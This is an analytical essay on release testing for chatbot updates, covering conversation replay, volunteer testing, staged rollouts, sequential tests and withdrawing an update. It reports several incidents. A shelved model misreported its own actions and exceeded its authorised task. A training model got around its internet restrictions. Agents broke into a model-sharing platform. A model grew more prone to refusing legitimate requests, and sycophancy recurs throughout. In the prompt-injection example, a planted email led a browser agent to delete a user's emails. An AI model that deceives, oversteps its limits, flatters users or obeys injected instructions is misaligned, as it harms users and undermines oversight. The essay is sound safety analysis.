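Replay's biggest advantage is that it covers a wider range of users. A responsible company keeps people in crisis out of an alpha phase, but it can replay their past conversations without exposing them to the candidate model. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If 200,000 sampled conversations came from 200,000 different users, that would be about 140 people, though their sampled messages might be about something else. Replay also largely avoids the selection bias of volunteer testing, because it isn't limited to people interested in testing a chatbot.

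Replaying past conversations does not cover everyone, however. Williams and colleagues used data only from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. People may well prefer Temporary Chats for their most private problems, which are important for testing the model's manner. Users had agreed to a general use of their data, but few probably imagined a later model continuing a conversation about something as personal as a divorce.

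Alpha testing and replay work well together. Suppose three alpha testers complain that the candidate encourages them to quit their jobs. The company can't tell from three volunteers how common this is, but it can write a grader for the fault and replay 200,000 ordinary conversations with both the old model and the candidate. If the rate rises from 40 to 300 per 100,000, the change is widespread. The company should also run a replay before the alpha phase, so that volunteers don't have to discover faults that a computer could have found.

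### One reply at a time

In the published method, the candidate writes a single reply and the conversation ends. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the candidate may imitate their style. The company could check for this by comparing the candidate's replies to opening messages with its replies in the middle of conversations.

Replay also can't show what the user would have done next. If the candidate model praises the bakery plan, the user may drop her doubts and ask for help with a resignation letter. The stored conversation contains only her response to the old model's advice.

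Williams and colleagues answer that simulating several turns in preliminary experiments did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is a fair reason to use the simpler method for the faults they measured, because their graders looked only at the last reply, and one reply is enough to show whether a model has lied about a tool. But the paper gives no numbers for these experiments, and OpenAI acknowledges that simulating more turns may become important for realism.

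The finding is very weak evidence about slow effects on users. Even a perfect simulation of ten turns would estimate how often the model writes bad replies, not whether a person is lonelier after a month. The user in those extra turns would also have to be simulated, and although a language model can imitate a lonely man's messages, it can't show whether he would stop seeing his friends.

OpenAI also tests models in longer conversations with a simulated user. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports such tests for an August 2026 update, covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulation may have exaggerated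 the problem, or the online experiments may have included too few such conversations to reveal it.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

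The researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent models. In the main paper's analysis, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for data two or three years old, but too weak to settle a close release decision.

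Errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with tools and long tasks as for the other categories. The sampled conversations may also be a poor source for testing a chatbot's manner, because about two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and people who know that researchers will publish their chats are unlikely to discuss private matters such as their marriages.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only slightly worse. Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched that of an automated Anthropic test on the 11 models included in both. An OpenAI model judged the replies, so its judgments may have favoured other OpenAI models.

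Outsiders can't do any of this before a release unless the company gives them access to the candidate model. After the release, they can replay WildChat conversations through the API, but the results may not apply to the ChatGPT website, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

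## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw a release

Replay and volunteers will both miss some faults, so the first weeks of general use are also a test. A staged rollout can limit the harm from those faults if the company notices them and acts. Software companies have largely automated this procedure, though mainly for faults such as crashes, which are much easier to measure than flattery.

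### Writing the plan

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system for Uber, the ride-hailing company. In their example, a feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next four days. Until the last day, a group of the same size keeps the old version for comparison. The system monitors measures such as the share of sessions that crash. If one gets significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, and either they or the system can switch the feature off.

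Before they start, the engineers also choose the smallest deterioration they want to detect, such as 2%. They complete the rollout only when the test has had a good chance of detecting it. Without this rule, a company could conclude that an update causes no problems when the test had too few people to reveal them.

The comparison group has to grow with the test group. Suppose a chatbot has a million users a day, each with one conversation. The old and new versions behave identically, and a classifier flags 2% of conversations on Friday and 6% on Saturday, when people discuss more personal problems. The company gives the new version to 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday, keeps everyone else on the old one, and combines the results from both days. The new version will have a flag rate of 5.9% and the old one 3.3%, because nearly all the new version's conversations took place on Saturday.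 Comparing groups of equal size on each day removes this false difference, which is a form of Simpson's paradox.

LinkedIn found that its rollouts were slow and inconsistent. In 2015 its employees used more than 300 different sequences of stages, and a typical experiment went through four stages of about six days each. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) proposes making the early stages as short as the risk allows, since their main purpose is to catch serious faults. Half the users then get the new version, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison. This stage lasts at least a week, because a one-day test would include too many heavy users. If users' responses may change over time, LinkedIn can keep about 5% of them on the old version for a month or more.

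A small stage can lose more money than a large one if it runs too long. Xu and colleagues give the example of a fault that reduces revenue by 1%. Two weeks at 10% of users might not reveal it, while two days at 50% would reveal it and lose less money. This argument applies less well to a very large chatbot. With 500 million weekly users, a 1% stage already includes five million people. Harms that develop slowly would still take time to appear in a larger stage, so a week at 50% would expose 250 million people without shortening the wait.

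A plan for a behaviourally sensitive update might therefore look like this (the limits are invented):

| Stage | Who gets the update | Minimum time | Widen if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in alpha | 1,000 of 2,000 volunteers | 3 weeks | Reports of unwarranted agreement are at most 2 points higher than on the old version | Reviewers confirm a new kind of dangerous advice |
| First release | A random 1% of users | 2 weeks | Replies that encourage dependence or delusion have risen by less than a quarter | Either kind has doubled |
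| Wider release | A random 10% | 1 week | The same limits hold in each major language | Either kind has doubled in any major language |
| General release | Everyone except a random 1% | 3 months | Not applicable | The comparison reveals a serious slow harm |

If a result meets neither condition, the company holds the release at its current size and investigates.

### How much harm a small stage prevents

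Suppose an update harms 0.01% of its users each week. If all 500 million users have it, it harms 50,000 people a week. A company that withdraws the update after four days will have harmed about 28,600 people (50,000 × 4/7). If it had first released the update to 1% of users for a week and found the fault there, it would have harmed 500.

The small stage might also miss the fault. If it catches the fault only half the time, and after a miss the company needs four days of full release to notice, the expected harm is

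500 + 0.5 × 28,600 = 14,800 people.

| Chance that the small stage catches the fault | Expected number of people harmed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29,100 |
| 50% | 14,800 |
| 90% | 3,400 |
| 99% | 800 |

The benefit depends mostly on the chance of detection. Shrinking the stage from 1% of users to 0.1% would spare 450 people, while each percentage point added to the chance of detection spares 286. The smaller stage is therefore worse if it lowers that chance by even two points.

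A release to 1% of users is probably large enough to reveal a small increase in a rare harm, but only if the company is counting cases. Suppose 0.07% of people on the old version show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and the update adds another 0.01%. With five million people on each version, there would be about 3,500 cases on the old version and 4,000 on the new one. That difference of 500 is well above the difference of about 90 that chance alone would typically produce.

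Engineers can also calculate the size of the next stage from a limit on harm. Zhao and colleagues describe a version in which Uber might try to avoid losing trips from more than 1,000 users. A chatbot company could accept at most a 10% chance of harming over 1,000 people in the coming week. If the results so far leave a 10% chance that the weekly rate of harm exceeds 0.01%, the next stage can include at most ten million people, or 2% of its users.

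### Checking the results every day

During a rollout, engineers want to check the results often so they can stop a bad update early. But ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the end. Even then, if the two versions are equally good, a conventional test has a 5% chance of showing a difference. Testing the accumulating data at five equally spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. With 20 looks it is about 25%, because each look is another opportunity for a large difference to appear by chance.

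Frequent checks can also lead a company to widen a release too soon. If it moves to the next stage as soon as the risk appears to be below the limit, it will sometimes do so because one day's results happened to be good.

A sequential test allows repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. The method at Uber gives the difference between the versions this margin of error:

√[ (*V*(*V* + *τ*)/*τ*) × (−2 ln *α* − ln(*V*/(*V* + *τ*))) ]

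Here *V* is the variance of the measured difference, which shrinks as more people take part. The engineers choose *τ* (tau) in advance to reflect the size of the differences they expect, and *α* (alpha) is the chance of a false alarm they will accept over the whole test. When *α* is 5% and *V* is a tenth of *τ*, the margin is about 3.04√*V*, compared with 1.96√*V* for a single conventional test. A difference of 2.5√*V* on the third day would therefore exceed the conventional margin but not this one.

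Under the stricter standard, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.3% would need up to about 25,000 people on each version, instead of 15,700, according to Zhao and colleagues' approximation. But it would detect that rise after about 15,600 on average, and a larger one sooner.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on real Uber data with an added artificial change averaging 5%. With hourly checks, it detected the change in 97% to 99% of runs, after an average of 44 to 58 hours depending on how fast the stages grew. When there was no change, it raised a false alarm in at most 1.5% of runs. A schedule that expanded to 10% of users on the second day, instead of 5%, detected the change six hours earlier but exceeded the engineers' limit on losses in 22% of runs, compared with 12% for the slower schedule.

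The test assumes that observations are independent, but conversations with the same person are not. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are and produces extra false alarms. Engineers can correct for this by keeping all of each user's conversations in the same group and estimating the variance from the groups.

Tracking many measures also makes false alarms more likely. LinkedIn followed more than 100 for most experiments, and if 100 independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is almost certain. At the 50% stage, its system therefore flags a release for a closer look if any of a handful of key measures is significantly worse at the usual 5% level. It applies a stricter rule to the rest, so a single bad result among 100 measures stops the release only if its p-value is 0.001 or less.

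LinkedIn's other settings suit a website better than a chatbot. In the early stages, the system scores the strength of the evidence that the risk is tolerable, from 0 to 1. It widens the release if the score is above about 0.83 and blocks widening if it is below about 0.01. If the score is still between the two after seven days, the system recommends widening. Xu and colleagues accepted a higher chance of widening a risky experiment because LinkedIn could identify bad experiments quickly. A company that may need weeks to recognise that a chatbot is flattering users should require stronger evidence before widening, and should hold the release if the test is undecided.

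When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, the system would have taken 71% of them to the 50% stage in a median of 12 days, about half the time the original experiments took. The researchers could not easily judge from historical data whether the final launch decisions would have been better.

### When the evidence conflicts

Because average scores can hide serious failures, Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each category of risk. In their example of a coding assistant, a new version must pass more than 95% of its database tests and have no security violations. They chose the limits for their own trial by intuition, and acknowledge that strict limits can cause false alarms and lenient ones can hide serious faults.

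*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems, separates harms that can reasonably be weighed against benefits from severe harms that can't. It subtracts the first kind from a system's benefits. For the second kind, it sets a maximum probability and excludes any system that exceeds it, whatever the benefits. For example, if a company's limit is one reply in a million that tells somebody to stop necessary medication, a candidate with three such replies in a million fails, even if it raises user satisfaction from 85% to 92%.

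Such limits should cover only severe harms, since few updates improve everything. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 November 2026. Its compliance with safety policy in difficult conversations with minors had risen from 77–80% to 91–94%, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the model also refused slightly more legitimate requests and did slightly worse on one test of extremist content. A rule against any decline would have blocked the update and its apparent benefits for minors.

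A few reports from testers can deserve more weight than a good average score. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault in the model's manner, and that at least three unconnected testers report it in 60% of those cases. Suppose also that three testers make the same complaint about 5% of the other 900 updates. The company would then receive 60 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so a warning would raise the chance of a real fault from 10% to 57%.

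The update might also win an A/B test on user satisfaction. If flattering updates win 70% of such tests and sound ones win 60%, then 42 of the correct warnings and 27 of the false ones are about updates that won, so the chance that the fault is real rises to 61%. A high average satisfaction score is evidence against a fault only if the fault would usually lower the score, and flattery often raises it.

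LinkedIn's system treats a large change in either direction as a risk, because Xu and colleagues had seen many cases where a rise in a measure turned out to be bad. A chatbot company could likewise investigate any sudden jump in approval or daily return rates before counting it as a success.

Holding a release at 1% is much less disruptive than withdrawing it, so it should require less evidence. Three similar reports might be enough to hold it while reviewers read the conversations and try to reproduce the fault on both versions.

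Someone also needs the authority to stop the launch. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch, but did not name the person or team who would decide. The decision-maker should not be the executive responsible for raising the number of daily users. OpenAI has since added at least one earlier check, an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in September 2026.

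The company should set its limits before it sees the results, because people can nearly always find a reason to accept a disappointing number. If the limit is two points and the result is three, somebody may say that the testers were unusually critical or that most complaints came from one forum. These objections may be correct, but probably nobody would have raised them if the result had been one point. At LinkedIn, reliability engineers and other colleagues approve the plan before an automated rollout begins, and the settings then become read-only. An AI company will sometimes have a good reason to change a limit, but it should record the reason and have someone outside the product team approve the change.

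### A launch stopped by internal tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

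The model had also improved in some ways, and was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That improvement may have been connected to the fault, since a more persistent model may be more inclined to carry on without permission. OpenAI did not let the gain outweigh the failures, the approach it had promised after the GPT-4o episode.

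The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify in the Wall Street Journal interview. Without the scores and limits, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a rule it had set in advance or made a judgement after seeing the results. Either way, the decision shows the company was willing to stop a launch because of a model's behaviour.

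Volunteers had no reported part in the decision, and they would have had trouble finding these faults. A volunteer who receives a false description of what a model did on her computer may have no way to tell. Giving volunteers a model that exceeds its authority would also have put their files and accounts at risk.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so the company seems to have skipped version 6.1. GPT-6.2 may be a corrected version of the shelved model or a separate one, but either way OpenAI soon had a new flagship model.

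### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic's browser extension for Claude went through a much longer series of stages. It reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for the user, which exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the AI in a web page or email. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email claimed that security rules required messages to be deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking first.

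*Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that Anthropic's red team ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios before the pilot. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic then invited 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals, to join from a waiting list. The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a tool was a good idea. The rate comes from deliberate attacks on Claude in its autonomous mode, whereas by default users had to approve high-risk actions. Even so, it was high enough to justify starting with a small group.

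Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, its announcement of August 2026, give the later steps:

| Date | Who had access | Some changes at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First version |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user changes tabs |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | A new default model, and work across several tabs |
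| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and plans that Claude can carry out after a single approval |
| 18 December | All paying subscribers | Control from Claude's desktop app |
| August 2026 | General availability on paid plans | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier considers safe |

Anthropic kept changing the product between stages, so each larger group received something that the previous group had only partly tested. Uber's method avoids this by giving each feature its own rollout. Anthropic's approach still limited the number of people at risk, but made it harder to apply one group's experience to the next.

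Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* explains the November step. In a new test, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and about 1% of attacks succeeded against the improved extension. Anthropic described this as a "meaningful risk" but considered the progress large enough to give the extension to all Max subscribers.

The 1% figure depended heavily on the attacks in the test. In 2026, Anthropic tried stronger attacks from professional red-teamers on Opus 4.5, which it had launched in November 2025. These attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, even with the best safeguards available in 2025. None of them succeeded against two newer models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, with the latest safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic retired the original test because its attacks no longer succeeded against the newest models.

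All these rates come from tests by Anthropic and its red-teamers, so they don't measure what the pilot users found. Anthropic wanted those users because its own tests could not reproduce the full variety of websites and requests in ordinary browsing. In 2026 it listed "real-world monitoring" as one of three sources of new attacks, alongside automated attackers and external red-teamers, but did not say how many came from each, so the published record doesn't show how much the pilot users contributed.

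Testers may also have encountered very few attacks. If one browsing session in 100,000 contains an attack, and 1,000 testers each have ten sessions a week for three weeks, the chance that any of them encounters one is only about 26%. Anthropic had also advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites, where an attack could do the most damage. The advice was sensible, but it made an uneventful pilot weak evidence of safety on those sites.

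### Withdrawing an update

Ordinary software companies can often withdraw a feature by switching it off. At Uber, a setting called a feature flag controls whether each user has the feature, and the old version is ready to take over. A chatbot company also needs enough computers running the old model to serve everyone who returns to it. If the company has already reassigned those computers to the new model, moving hundreds of millions of people back will take time.

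At the invented rate of harm, a full release harms about 7,100 people a day, while a 1% release harms about 71. A rollback that takes 24 hours, as GPT-4o's did, therefore leaves far fewer people harmed if it happens during a small stage. Engineers can reduce some of the harm during the rollback by changing the system prompt, but they should test that change too.

An automatic alarm doesn't guarantee a quick response. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. Stopping a training run is a different task from moving users to another model, but a release plan should still name someone on duty who can stop the rollout without calling a meeting.

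The previous version may have the same fault as the release being withdrawn. For example, when OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025, the model it restored was also too flattering. A company should therefore test the previous version for the fault before restoring it, and keep at least one older version available. An older version may be worse at mathematics or lack a recent security fix, so the company might restore it only for conversations about personal matters, if it can identify them reliably.

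Some users will also prefer the version they are about to lose. Volunteers who have spent three weeks with a warm candidate may object when the company withdraws it, as many users did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The company can prepare volunteers by giving them an end date when they enrol. It can also let users choose between versions for a while, as OpenAI did by keeping GPT-6 available after it introduced GPT-6.2. But if the company has found the new version dangerous, it should stop offering it, even to users who prefer it.

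Rolling back an update can't reverse everything it has done. A person who resigned from her job on the chatbot's advice does not get the job back. The company should correct any misleading notes that the new version left in the chatbot's memory. It should also tell the affected users what went wrong, since some may still be relying on the advice.

### What an alpha phase costs

The most obvious drawback of an alpha phase is delay. Three-week alpha phases before each of GPT-4o's five major updates would have totalled 15 weeks in a year, although engineers could have worked on the next update in the meantime. Delay can also harm users if the old version is worse. The GPT-5 update of October 2025 handled difficult conversations about mental health much better than the version before it, and volunteer testing would have kept the worse version in use for another three weeks. For an update that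 corrects a serious fault, a company could shorten the alpha phase and rely more on prepared conversations and a small first stage.

Companies can delay a release when they think the danger is serious. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had paused its work and then taken extra time to make the launch safe. Such delays can also affect competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the pause could put OpenAI on a different release schedule from Anthropic as both prepared for expected stock-market listings. A slight change in tone is a much weaker reason to fall behind a rival than a risk of cyberattacks, so the alpha phase would be easy to cut when a deadline approached.

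Leaks are a smaller problem for most updates. Among several thousand volunteers, somebody will probably photograph the screen. The company could require confidentiality, but comparing notes in public helped people recognise GPT-4o's flattery, and testers would then find that harder to do. A leaked change of tone may reveal little that rivals could not learn at launch. A leak would matter more for a model with new abilities. Attackers might also volunteer so they can look for weaknesses before release.

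The greatest risk of an alpha phase may be false reassurance. An alpha phase might have a 30% chance of finding the hypothetical fault that harms 0.01% of users each week. If it misses the fault and the company still runs its 1% stage, that stage catches the fault half the time. With both checks, expected harm falls from 14,800 people to about 10,400, ignoring harm to the few volunteers. But if the company trusts the alpha phase enough to skip the 1% stage, expected harm rises to about 20,000. The 10,400 figure is itself optimistic, because it depends on the two checks missing faults independently. Volunteers and ordinary users may well overlook the same kind of flattery, especially if the company asks both groups only whether they like the new version.
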